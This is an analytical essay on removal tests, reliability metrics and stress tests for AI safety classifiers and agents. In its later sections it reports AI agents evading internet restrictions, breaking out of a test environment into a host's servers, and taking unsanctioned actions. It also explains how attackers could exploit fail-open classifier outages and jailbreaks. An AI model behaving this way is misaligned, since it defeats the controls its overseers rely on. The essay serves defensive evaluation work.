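1. Fill a table A with N rows of random on/off settings, with one column for each of the k components.
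2. Fill a table B in the same way.
3. For each component, copy A and replace that component's column with the one from B.
4. Run the system with the settings in every row of A, B and the k copies.

This takes N(k + 2) runs. Write a, b and c for the results in the same row of A, of B and of the copy for component i. Two standard estimators are

Sᵢ ≈ average of b × (c − a), divided by Var(Y),

Tᵢ ≈ average of (a − c)², divided by 2 × Var(Y).

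The settings behind a and c differ at most in component i, so the difference between a and c shows that component's effect. The formula for Tᵢ is Jansen's. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) found it to be among the most accurate in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*. With 27 components and N = 1,000, the procedure takes 29,000 runs. For two classifiers, the procedure is unnecessary because the four harm rates give the exact indices.

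These estimators assume that the same settings always give the same result, which isn't true of a single request to an AI system. Suppose the evaluator sent one new harmful request per row and recorded 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Jansen's formula would give a total index of about 96% for each classifier and 88% for the search tool, though the tool has no effect on harm, because most of the differences between a and c would come from chance. The evaluator should first measure a harm rate for each setting over many requests, and N should be the number of settings, not requests.

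Liu tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, so the variance can be split in a similar way using real runs. When every combination is tested, the first-order indices add up to the share of variance explained by a model that sums the components' separate effects. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, that share was 91.6%. Adding the ten pairwise interactions to the model raised the share only to 93.7% and worsened predictions for left-out combinations. Liu concludes that developers can assess the value of each component independently.

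That conclusion is too strong. Versions with tool use averaged an F1 score of 0.204, compared with 0.043 for versions without it, and this difference accounts for most of the variance. When one component has such a large effect, interactions can make up only a small percentage of the variance, even where they determine whether another component is worth having. In Liu's results, some components lower the score in one combination and raise it in another.

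### What realistic outage rates change

The indices depend on the assumption that each classifier runs half the time, which no sensible operator would choose. If both classifiers miss the same requests, each has a first-order index of 33%, and their interaction index is also 33%. As with the Shapley values, these figures are close to those for independent misses, even though the full system's harm rate is ten times higher. This is because the case with no classifiers dominates both calculations.

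Suppose instead that each classifier is down 0.1% of the time, nearly nine hours a year, and fails open. If the outages are independent, the average harm rate is

0.999² × 0.2% + 2 × 0.999 × 0.001 × 2% + 0.001² × 20% ≈ 0.204%.

The first-order indices are now 48% each, and the interaction's share has fallen from 25% to 4%. The interaction is small only because the simulated outages almost never overlap, but an analyst could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifiers' ability to cover for each other barely matters.

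If both classifiers run on the same server and always go down together, the average is

0.999 × 0.2% + 0.001 × 20% ≈ 0.220%.

| | Independent outages | Shared outages |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 0.204% | 0.220% |
| Time per year with both down | 32 seconds | 8.8 hours |
| Harm rate during that time | 20% | 20% |

The averages are almost the same, though the shared outages leave the model without either classifier for about a thousand times as long. The variance of the harm rate over time is also about 57 times larger. Sobol's decomposition requires independent inputs, so the analyst can't treat the two classifiers as separate inputs here. The right input is the server, which accounts for all the variance. Even then, variance is a crude summary. Puy and colleagues caution in *sensobol* that it may represent uncertainty poorly when results are highly skewed. This harm rate is highly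 skewed because it is nearly always 0.2% and occasionally 20%.

The averages also assume that harmful requests arrive evenly through the year. If attackers notice the shared outage and 1% of the year's harmful requests arrive during it, instead of 0.1%, the average harm rate rises to about 0.4%.

Outages don't have to coincide completely to cause trouble. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, considers two barriers that can fail separately or through a common cause. The chance that both fail is

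q + (1 − q) × q₁ × q₂,

where q is the probability of the common cause, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the separate failures. If each classifier is independently down 0.1% of the time, both are down 0.0001% of the time. A shared fault lasting five minutes a year has a probability of about 0.001%, and it makes a double outage eleven times as likely. The paper recommends barriers that use different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For classifiers, the equivalent would be separate servers, and separate providers if possible.

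The formula applies to misses as well as outages. Suppose 2% of harmful requests use an attack that gets past both classifiers, each classifier's overall miss rate stays at 10%, and the remaining misses are independent. Both classifiers then miss about 2.65% of harmful requests instead of 1%, and the assistant's harm rate rises from 0.2% to 0.53%. Testing each classifier alone would not reveal the increase, because each still misses 10%.

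Independence matters even more when a system has more protections. In an example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, several safety techniques that each fail 1% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing if their failures are independent. A one in a million chance of something causing them all to fail together would make that outcome 10,000 times as likely.

### Importance measures from fault trees

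Reliability engineers usually describe such systems with a fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to its causes. For the invented assistant, the unwanted event is a harmful answer reaching the user. This happens only if the model answers a harmful request *and* both classifiers let the request through. A classifier lets a harmful request through if it fails to flag the request *or* is down.

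*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the event. Without outages, the assistant has only one minimal cut set, in which the model answers and both classifiers miss. If the classifiers share a server, the assistant also has a two-member set, in which the model answers and the server is down. Small cut sets deserve attention because fewer things have to go wrong.

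Three common measures compare the present risk R with the risk when a particular failure is certain and when it is impossible:

- Birnbaum importance = R(certain) − R(impossible)
- Risk achievement worth = R(certain) / R
- Fussell–Vesely importance = [R − R(impossible)] / R

Fussell–Vesely importance is meant to measure the share of current risk that involves a given failure. For the assistant, the formula above gives that share exactly for the model's harmful answers and the classifiers' misses, and approximately for outages.

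The harm rate R is 0.2%. If the input classifier missed everything, the rate would be 2%, and if it missed nothing, the rate would be zero. For a miss by this classifier, Birnbaum importance is therefore 2 percentage points, risk achievement worth is 10, and Fussell–Vesely importance is 1. The leave-one-out effect is 1.8 points, slightly less than Birnbaum importance, because it compares having no classifier with having the real one rather than a perfect one.

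The table adds the same measures for three other failures. The last two rows use the outage rates above, with independent outages in one case and a shared server in the other.

| Failure | Birnbaum importance (points) | Risk achievement worth | Fussell–Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers a harmful request | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Input classifier misses a request | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Input classifier is down | 1.8 | 9.9 | 0.009 |
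| Shared server is down | 19.8 | 91 | 0.09 |

An operator needs more than one of these columns. Permanently losing the input classifier would raise harm about tenfold, but eliminating its rare outages would lower average harm by less than 1%. The classifier therefore needs monitoring, but paying for higher uptime would achieve little. Moving one classifier off the shared server would help more. It would make the outages independent, reduce average harm by about 7%, and nearly eliminate the hours when no classifier is running.

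Fussell–Vesely importance can't rank the model and the classifier, because every harmful answer requires both to fail. Risk achievement worth depends on how much the classifiers' misses overlap. If both classifiers miss exactly the same requests, the risk achievement worth of a miss by the input classifier falls from 10 to 1, because the output classifier already stops everything the input classifier would have stopped. Birnbaum importance stays at 2 points.

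### Rare events and shared random numbers

A simple simulation of outages is very inefficient. If both classifiers are independently down 0.1% of the time, a million randomly drawn moments contain on average one at which both are down. Estimating this probability to within about 10% takes 100 million draws, because the relative standard error for a small probability p after N draws is roughly

1 / √(N × p).

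Importance sampling makes the rare event common in the simulation and then corrects for it. The analyst sets each classifier's simulated downtime to 50%, so a quarter of the draws have both down. Each of those draws gets the weight

(0.001 / 0.5)² = 0.000004,

which is the true probability divided by the simulated one. The estimate is 0.25 × 0.000004 = 0.0001%, as it should be, and about 300 draws are enough for a 10% error.

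A removal test uses the same idea. The evaluator switches both classifiers off instead of waiting for an outage, measures a harm rate of 20%, and multiplies it by a weight, the probability that both are out at once. That weight is wrong if it assumes the outages are independent when they actually coincide. The correct probability is then 0.1%, a thousand times higher. Running more simulations can't correct this error, so the operator has to check the independence assumption against incident records.

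Common random numbers help in comparing two versions of a system. Suppose the input classifier's miss rate rises from 10% to 11%, which raises the harm rate from 0.2% to 0.22%. If the analyst simulates the two versions separately, chance differences easily hide the change. The analyst can instead give every simulated request one random number for the model and one for each classifier, and use the same numbers in both versions. The outcomes then differ only for requests that the worse classifier newly misses, and the comparison needs about 21 times fewer draws.

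Kim and Park applied this to their robot by using one random seed for all the runs in an order. It works less well with language models because removing a component changes the text the model reads, and once the answers diverge, the same random number applies to a different choice. The evaluator can still use the same task, simulated user and tool replies for each version.

### Drawing uncertain miss rates

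The assistant's miss rates have so far been exact, but an evaluator knows such rates only from tests. Suppose the model answered 40 of 200 harmful requests and each classifier missed 20 of 200. A risk model carries the uncertainty through to the harm rate:

1. Draw a plausible answer rate for the model and a plausible miss rate for each classifier. A beta distribution describes which true rates are plausible after a test of a given size.
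2. Draw which classifiers are down, using outage rates from operating records.
3. Calculate the harm rate for this draw.
4. Repeat many thousands of times and record the average and the range.

When the simulation leaves out outages and assumes that misses are independent, the harm rate averages about 0.22%, and 95% of draws fall between roughly 0.1% and 0.4%. The range is this wide because of the size of the tests.

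The tests didn't show that the two classifiers' misses are independent, though. Suppose the evaluator doesn't know what share of the input classifier's misses the output classifier also misses, and draws it uniformly between 10% (independent misses) and 100% (identical ones). The average harm rate rises to about 1.2%. This fivefold increase comes entirely from the assumed distribution, so a report that gave only the 1.2% would present a guess as a finding.

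Sobol indices are more useful here than for switching classifiers on and off, because the inputs really are uncertain over the ranges drawn. The first-order index is 74% for the unknown overlap, 14% for the input classifier's miss rate and 6% for the model's answer rate. Testing each classifier on thousands more requests would therefore narrow the range very little. The evaluator should have both classifiers score the same requests, which measures the overlap directly.

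### The misuse safety case

The harm rate doesn't measure how much damage harmful answers lead to. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, has to address that damage too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects tests of safeguards to an estimate of risk. Its example is an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The developer's safeguards include refusal training, input and output classifiers, identity checks and account bans.

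Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards reduce risk by slowing people down. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long it takes them. Account bans would interrupt this work, so testers keep their accounts in the main test and the developer adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. Other testers measure how long it takes to get a new account.

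An "uplift model" turns these times into a yearly risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here, a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f describes how long people are willing to spend on an attempt, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. If a novice needs r requests and makes Q a day, the work takes r/Q days without safeguards. Getting around the safeguards adds E(r) days to the time the novice needs to reach the same chance of success.

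Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 novices a year make an attempt, and each has a 10% chance of success if they persist long enough to make 120 requests. At two requests a day, this takes 60 days, and safeguards add another 90.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.04 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 60 | 30% | 0.60 |
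| Assistant with safeguards | 150 | 5% | 0.10 |

The assistant adds 0.56 expected successes a year without safeguards and 0.06 with them, so removing all the safeguards raises expected successes by 0.5 a year. This comparison treats the safeguards as a single component that includes the model's own refusals, because Clymer and colleagues' unprotected assistant answers everything. To isolate the effect of one classifier, the developer would have to repeat the timed test with only that classifier removed. If testers then needed 30 extra days instead of 90, and 15% of novices persisted that long, expected successes would rise from 0.10 to 0.30.

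Clymer and colleagues also simulate the sudden loss of the safeguards. Attempts begin at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes every safeguard useless. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue faster without the safeguards. With the paper's example settings, the risk passes the developer's limit three months after the jailbreak. The developer's plan allows one month to respond, so the plan would work in this simulation.

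The three-month figure depends on attempts being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause great harm within days. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, which is optimistic because news of a working jailbreak could attract people who had given up or never started. The limit would then be reached sooner.

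When jailbreaks are rare, it can be hard to test how well the developer's patches work. The paper suggests making several variations of each jailbreak a tester finds and giving them to different testers. This resembles splitting, a rare-event method that copies a simulated case once it is partway to the event, so that more cases reach the later stages.

Only the testers' times would be direct measurements of the safeguards. Experts would estimate the number of attempts, the damage and how long people persist, and would use capability tests to help estimate the chance of success. All the values in the paper are illustrative, including those used to calculate the three months, so the paper demonstrates a method but provides no evidence about any actual assistant.

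### Risk models with different levels of access

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Monte Carlo draws combine the uncertainty in all four. The researchers assume that attackers have full access to the AI's capabilities, either by getting around safeguards or by using a modified open model. The models therefore estimate risk without working safeguards, and can't be used to measure how much risk the safeguards prevent.

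The figures for attacks without AI come from incident data and expert review. The estimated effect of AI rests on judgment. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated it for one kind of attack, and language models acting as experts estimated it for all nine kinds. AI systems' scores on two hacking benchmarks are real data, but people or models had to guess what those scores mean for actual attacks.

In two of the nine models, AI at the level of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language models' prediction that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the shape of the distributions. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the original data, which lowered the mean. For example, a lognormal quantity with a median of 1 has a mean of about 2 if its 95% range runs from 0.1 to 10, but only 1.06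 if the range runs from 0.5 to 2. An analyst comparing risk with and without a safeguard should therefore check that the difference doesn't come from one estimate having a narrower range than the other.

Murray and colleagues also measured which factors contributed most to the uncertainty. They used Borgonovo's indices, which compare whole distributions instead of variances and so suit skewed results better than Sobol indices do. All four factors contributed similarly, so better data on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

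As of September 2026, the field still had few methods for assigning probabilities to scenarios, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) vary the protections around a model, but only all together. They multiply the expected harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly above 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download.

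With their central assumptions, restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year in harm. The calculation starts from an outside estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As the damage estimate rises across that interval, the permitted exposure falls from about 7.5% to 0.75% of the public level.

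The evidence on capabilities is limited. In a simulated attack on a company network, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors, the success rates and the number of attacks of each kind themselves, so the 1.5% is a target for restricted access, not a measurement of what any access scheme achieves. They note that an auditor checking whether a scheme meets this target would need to know how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get past the monitoring and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks.

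## Using removal tests to prepare a deployment for failures

Removing the hypothetical assistant's input classifier raises its harm rate from 0.2% to 2%, but an operator can't decide what to do during an outage from that figure alone. The operator also needs a stress test, which involves deliberately causing outages that could really happen and recording the damage, how long it takes someone to notice, and how long the system takes to return to normal.

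### Choosing realistic absences

Outage records are the best guide to which components become unavailable and for how long. They matter most when an operator rents a safety check from another company and can't inspect how it works. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, sells one such check for the prompts that people send to AI applications. *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* (2025) introduced the check's detection of unsafe content, which Cloudflare built with the language model Llama.

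On October 27, 2026, this kind of detection began to fail intermittently. Cloudflare's *Issues with AI Security for Apps* (2026) shows that the company was investigating at 16:31 UTC and had identified the problem by 16:34. Neither update gave an end time or stated whether prompts passed unchecked or were stopped when detection failed. To find out, a customer has to ask the provider or, better, simulate the failure in its own software and observe what happens to the prompts.

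An intermittent failure needs its own absence condition. Suppose the assistant's input classifier skips 30% of requests at random and lets them pass. The average harm rate is

0.7 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 2% = 0.74%,

well below the 2% of a complete outage. But a user can send the same prompt again. The chance that at least one of ten copies skips the check is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, even for a prompt that a working classifier would block every time.

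Outages of similar checks have lasted from minutes to weeks. For 21 minutes in May 2026, a Cloudflare service failed to scan some prompts correctly for confidential data, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway Prompts not scanned for DLP* (2026). IsDown's *Cloudflare WAF* (2025) lists two days of errors in a scanner for malicious uploads. Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) describes a fault in detecting automated visitors that affected some customers before April 1. The company began turning the detections back on on May 18, at least 47 days later.

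The next table applies those lengths to the assistant's input classifier, assuming that it fails open and that 100 harmful requests arrive every hour.

| Length of outage | Harmful answers with the classifier | Harmful answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 minutes | 0.07 | 0.7 |
| 2 days | 9.6 | 96 |
| 47 days | 226 | 2,256 |

One outage of 47 days does as much damage as more than 3,000 outages of 21 minutes. A stress test should therefore include a long failure that triggers no alarm, even if nearly all recorded outages were short.

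The operator also has to look for components that could fail together. BTW Media describes an OpenAI incident that the company worked with an outside infrastructure provider to fix. OpenAI listed 12 affected components in its API, four in its coding product Codex and two in ChatGPT. These are status-page categories, so the counts don't show how badly each one failed, but they do show that buying two products from one company may provide little protection. To find such dependencies, the operator can list the server, provider, network connection and access key that each component needs, then test removing anything that appears more than once.

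### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of faults into a system. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), engineers use it mainly because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Chaos engineering applies fault injection to systems in use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces the practice to Netflix's Simian Army, a set of programs that caused failures in the company's service to check that it could survive them. Netflix engineers described the method in a 2016 article, *Chaos Engineering*.

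For an AI system, an experiment of this kind could go as follows:

1. Choose a measure that is normally steady, such as accuracy, and use the removal test to predict how far it will move.
2. Set the level at which the experiment must stop.
3. Cause the absence in a test environment and, if that goes well and the risk is acceptable, on a small share of live traffic.
4. Note when the fault began, when the first alert came, when someone acted and when the measure returned to normal.

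The prediction matters because a surprise is often the most useful result. If removing the search tool lowers accuracy by 10 points instead of the expected 3, something else in the system probably depends on search.

The test environment needs its own barriers when the experiment removes a safeguard. OpenAI describes a test in which UK AISI switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity classifiers to measure its underlying ability, and gave it live internet access. The model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. UK AISI thinks this may have happened partly because nobody had told the agents explicitly how they were allowed to use the internet.

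Live tests are reasonable for components whose absence costs only some quality. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 ordinary requests a day and the operator removes the search tool for 1% of them. The other 99% form a huge comparison group, so the number of requests needed without the tool is

n = 7.85 × (0.1771 + 0.1600/99) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,560.

The test takes less than two days, and users get about 47 fewer correct answers, assuming software can check the answers. If people have to grade them, a paired test outside the live system is cheaper. The operator should assign whole sessions rather than single requests, because losing a tool in one turn can affect later turns.

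Nobody should let a safety classifier fail open for real users as a test. The operator can measure the harm from such a failure in a closed environment and use live traffic only to rehearse safer responses, such as rerouting requests to a fallback. To test the alarm, the operator can switch the classifier off for its own test accounts and send known harmful prompts through them.

### Fault-injection studies of AI agents

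*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of tool failures. It classified faults reported in 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that connect models to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It then used a program placed between the agent and its tools to introduce faults in the proportions found in those threads. About 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or calls that never returned.

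The researchers gave 25 tasks to two open models, one with 20 billion parameters and one with 120 billion, in each of three agent frameworks. They ran every task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. In the first condition, the agent reached its tools directly. In the second, the program ran between the agent and its tools but changed nothing, to confirm that it did no harm by itself. In the third, the program introduced faults.

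With faults, the average task-completion score, which another model assigned, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished 88 to 97% of their runs, compared with 95 to 100% without faults. An operator who monitored only whether runs finished would have missed most of the drop in task completion.

The drop in score also depended on the task. Scores fell by 97% on a task that relied on live data about video games and by 19% on unit conversion. In one conversion run, the agent calculated everything from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but only 1.2 for using tools appropriately. A good score under faults may therefore mean that the agent never used the broken tool. In 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, no fault occurred, often because the agent made no tool call. Without these runs, the drop in score is 67% instead of 60%.

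The larger model coped no better with faults than the smaller one. It finished 91.1% of runs under faults, against 95.6% for the smaller model, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from −0.2 to 9.3 points. The estimates of how much of its normal score each model kept are too uncertain to rule out a real advantage for either. Both models come from the same family, so the study is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

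The 60% fall also does not predict what would happen on an ordinary day, because the fault mix reflects what people report on GitHub, and they are much more likely to report a fault that keeps coming back than one that disappears. About 91% of the mix were permanent faults, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults that actually occurred were brief or intermittent. An operator preparing for something like Cloudflare's October failure would therefore learn little from these runs.

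A fault can mislead an agent in two ways that an overall score doesn't separate. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied customer-service agents for a shop and an airline in 1,191 runs with faults. In one kind of fault, the agent uses a tool to change a flight, and the tool reports success although the booking is unchanged. Looking up the booking would reveal the error. One agent may look it up and still tell the customer that the flight has changed, while another may say so before looking.

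In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these runs, and too late in the other 27. If the evidence usually comes too late, the operator can make the software look up every booking after a change. An extra lookup won't help if the agent already has the evidence and disregards it, in which case the operator needs a different model or different instructions.

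### Failures that no health check detects

Many operators rely on health checks, which regularly confirm that each component is running and responding quickly. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), presented at an ICML workshop, describes a system in which every such check passed while the answers got much worse. The system searched for documents, and a model wrote answers from them. Someone rebuilt the search index, which changed the scale of the numbers that represented each document. As a result, the search returned irrelevant documents and the model wrote confident wrong answers. The system's F1 score dropped from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for 11 days.

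The search and the model were both present, so removing either one would not have reproduced this failure. The operator would have to corrupt the data passed between them, for example by replacing a third of the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones, and then see whether anyone notices.

A daily test of the whole system would probably have caught the problem at once. Suppose the operator sends 100 questions with known answers every day and raises an alarm if fewer than 70 are right. If we treat the two F1 scores as success rates of 82% and 59% for simplicity, the healthy system would trigger a false alarm about once every two to three years, while the damaged one would have about a 98% chance of triggering the alarm on the first day. The test questions have to go through the same search, classifiers and instructions as users' questions, or the test could miss the damaged connection.

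Paul and Nandy analyzed 150 incidents and injected faults into a system with six components. They report that circuit breakers, which automatically stop using a part that keeps failing, reduced the spread of failures by 89%. Checks on the meaning of what one component passes to the next caught 81% of silent degradation between them. No single protection shortened average recovery time by more than 40%, but three or more together shortened it by 71%.

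These percentages are less reliable than the account of the failure because the presentation gives no margins of error and compares recovery times using groups of incidents that the researchers matched afterwards. Teams that install three protections may also have more staff on call, which would shorten recovery regardless of the protections. An operator can start from the list of protections and measure their effect by switching them off in its own tests.

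### Deciding in advance when to stop

An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On September 20, 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got around the company's internet restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop failed to end the run, and engineers stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

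OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), states that the company had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. According to the report, the failure of the automatic stop also led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped at all. Perhaps some people assumed that the run was allowed because it was still going. OpenAI has since added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access. It also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that it will retrain the affected model from a fresh start.

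Nearly nine tenths of the time between the start of the behavior and the manual stop passed after a person had acknowledged the alert, so faster detection would hardly have helped. A removal test of the automatic stop might have helped. In this test, the operator starts a harmless run, disables the automatic stop, triggers an alert and measures how long the staff take to end the run themselves.

People on call have to decide quickly and with incomplete information, so they need a rule set beforehand. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were warning signs before the breach, but staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*,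 reported in August that the company had paused some training and announced new security protocols. Under OpenAI's rule from that month, teams that receive a highest-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule is useful because it makes teams pause when they are unsure. If the teams had applied it to the September alert, the run would have ended about two hours earlier.

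An operator can calculate a similar rule for a missing classifier. Write h₀ for the normal harm rate, λ for the number of harmful requests per hour and T for the hours between the start of the fault and the moment the service stops. If the operator will accept B additional harmful answers on average, the harm rate during the outage must stay below

h* = h₀ + B / (λ × T).

The next table gives this limit for the invented assistant when B is 1. The third row combines a 15-minute detection time with 30 minutes to decide, and the last row uses the times from the September incident.

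| Time until the service stops | Limit at 100 harmful requests an hour | Limit at 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60% | 6.2% |
| 15 minutes | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 45 minutes | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| 2.8 hours | 0.56% | 0.24% |

The harm rate is 2% when one classifier is down and 20% when both are. At the usual level of misuse, an operator who can reliably stop the service within 15 minutes can let one classifier fail open, meaning that requests continue without its check, but not both. If stopping takes 45 minutes, the operator can't let even one fail open. During an attack with 1,000 harmful requests an hour, only an automatic stop is fast enough. Operators should use the stopping time measured in a drill, because the planned time holds only if everything works.

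The harm rate is uncertain too. If the system gave 10 harmful answers to 500 requests in the removal test, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%. The operator should compare that upper figure with the limit. At 15 minutes and the usual level of misuse, it still narrowly passes.

The limit doesn't determine what the system should do instead, which depends on how the operator weighs correct answers against harmful ones. In the earlier example with 100,000 requests, rerouting prevented 1.8 harmful answers but lost 9,990 correct ones, so it is worthwhile if preventing one harmful answer is worth more than 5,550 correct answers. Failing closed is worthwhile if preventing one is worth more than about 350,000. If the number of harmful requests rises a hundredfold, these thresholds fall to about 56 and 3,500. An operator can therefore reasonably fail open when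 harmful requests are rare and fail closed during an attack, as long as it can tell when an attack is happening.

### Bringing a component back

Restoring a component can also cause a failure. OpenAI describes an outage that began after a circuit breaker paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service together. A removal test that ended once the pause took effect would have missed this failure.

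The stress test should therefore continue until the component is back and the backlog has cleared. In May, Cloudflare waited through a stable weekend before turning its bot detections back on in phases. The operator should count recovery time until the measured quality is normal again, which may be well after the component's status changes to "running".

### Repeating the tests after an upgrade

A component can go from useful to harmful when the model changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

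One deleted instruction told the model to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments without this rule, so Anthropic accepted that the rule was sometimes wrong. Newer models can judge from the surrounding code how much to comment, and for them the rule mainly conflicted with what users asked for. Anthropic found several such conflicts within single requests when it read records of its own staff's use.

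Removing the same text from an older model's prompt would probably have made that model perform worse. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic explained that older models still get the full prompt and that each model now has its own prompt. The team runs all its evaluations on every new model. An operator who offers several models therefore needs a separate removal test for each one.

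"No measurable loss" is a null result, and Anthropic's page gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. Anthropic's chosen evaluations had also failed to reveal an instruction's effect earlier that year, as its April postmortem showed. Some of the strict guidance in the old prompt was meant to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting files, which ordinary coding tasks seldom test for. Wu said the team isn't completely confident that a change to the prompt is an improvement. That uncertainty is a reason to test the shorter prompt in situations where the deleted guidance would have mattered.

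Upgrading the model also changes the stopping rules. If a new model declined 60% of harmful requests instead of 80%, the assistant's harm rate with one classifier missing would double to 4%. The operator would have to recalculate every limit, even though the classifiers had not changed.

Old tests can miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. After an upgrade, the operator should repeat the old removal tests and start with few users, because records of their use can suggest new tests.

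### What a report must state

An outsider can check a removal test only if the report gives enough information to repeat the comparison or at least recalculate the result. The table lists the information needed, with example entries for a test of the invented assistant's input classifier.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Date of the test, and versions of the model, instructions, tools, classifiers and fallback |
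| Absence condition | Input classifier fails open; the output classifier keeps running; no other component uses the missing score |
| Evidence that the fault occurred | Log confirms that all 500 requests skipped the classifier |
| Test cases | 500 harmful requests and where they came from; the same requests for both versions; number of rewordings |
| Attackers | None; each request sent once, with no attempt to adapt |
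| Results | 1 harmful answer with the classifier and 10 without it |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals of 0.005% to 1.1% with the classifier and 1.0% to 3.7% without it |
| Scoring | Who or what judged the answers; how refusals and fallback answers counted; every excluded run |
| Response | Minutes to the first alert, to the stop and to normal service |
| Decision rule | The harm limit, the date the operator set it and who may stop the service |

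For paired tests, the report should also give the number of cases on which only one version failed, because the two overall rates aren't enough to calculate the margin of error. If the fault feeds an agent false information, the report should state in how many runs the agent received evidence against that information before first using it. He et al. recommend reporting this before interpreting the result as the agent's failure to heed evidence.

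Publishing a test's materials helps even when other teams can't repeat the test exactly. Iannillo and colleagues released their code, data and fault schedule. The schedule uses a fixed random seed, and the software records every fault that occurs, but the agents' answers still vary from run to run. Another team can check the method and the average results but can't reproduce each transcript.

Reports on real incidents need some of the same information. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a new framework under which OpenAI's published reports are to cover what happened, any harms and how the company discovered the problem. For a failed safeguard, a reader also needs to know when the fault began, when it ended and whether requests passed unchecked in the meantime. Of these details, Cloudflare's two October updates gave only the start time.

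Some details would help attackers, such as the exact load at which a classifier fails open. The operator can give those to an outside auditor and leave them out of the public version, but should state there what kind of information is missing and who has checked it.
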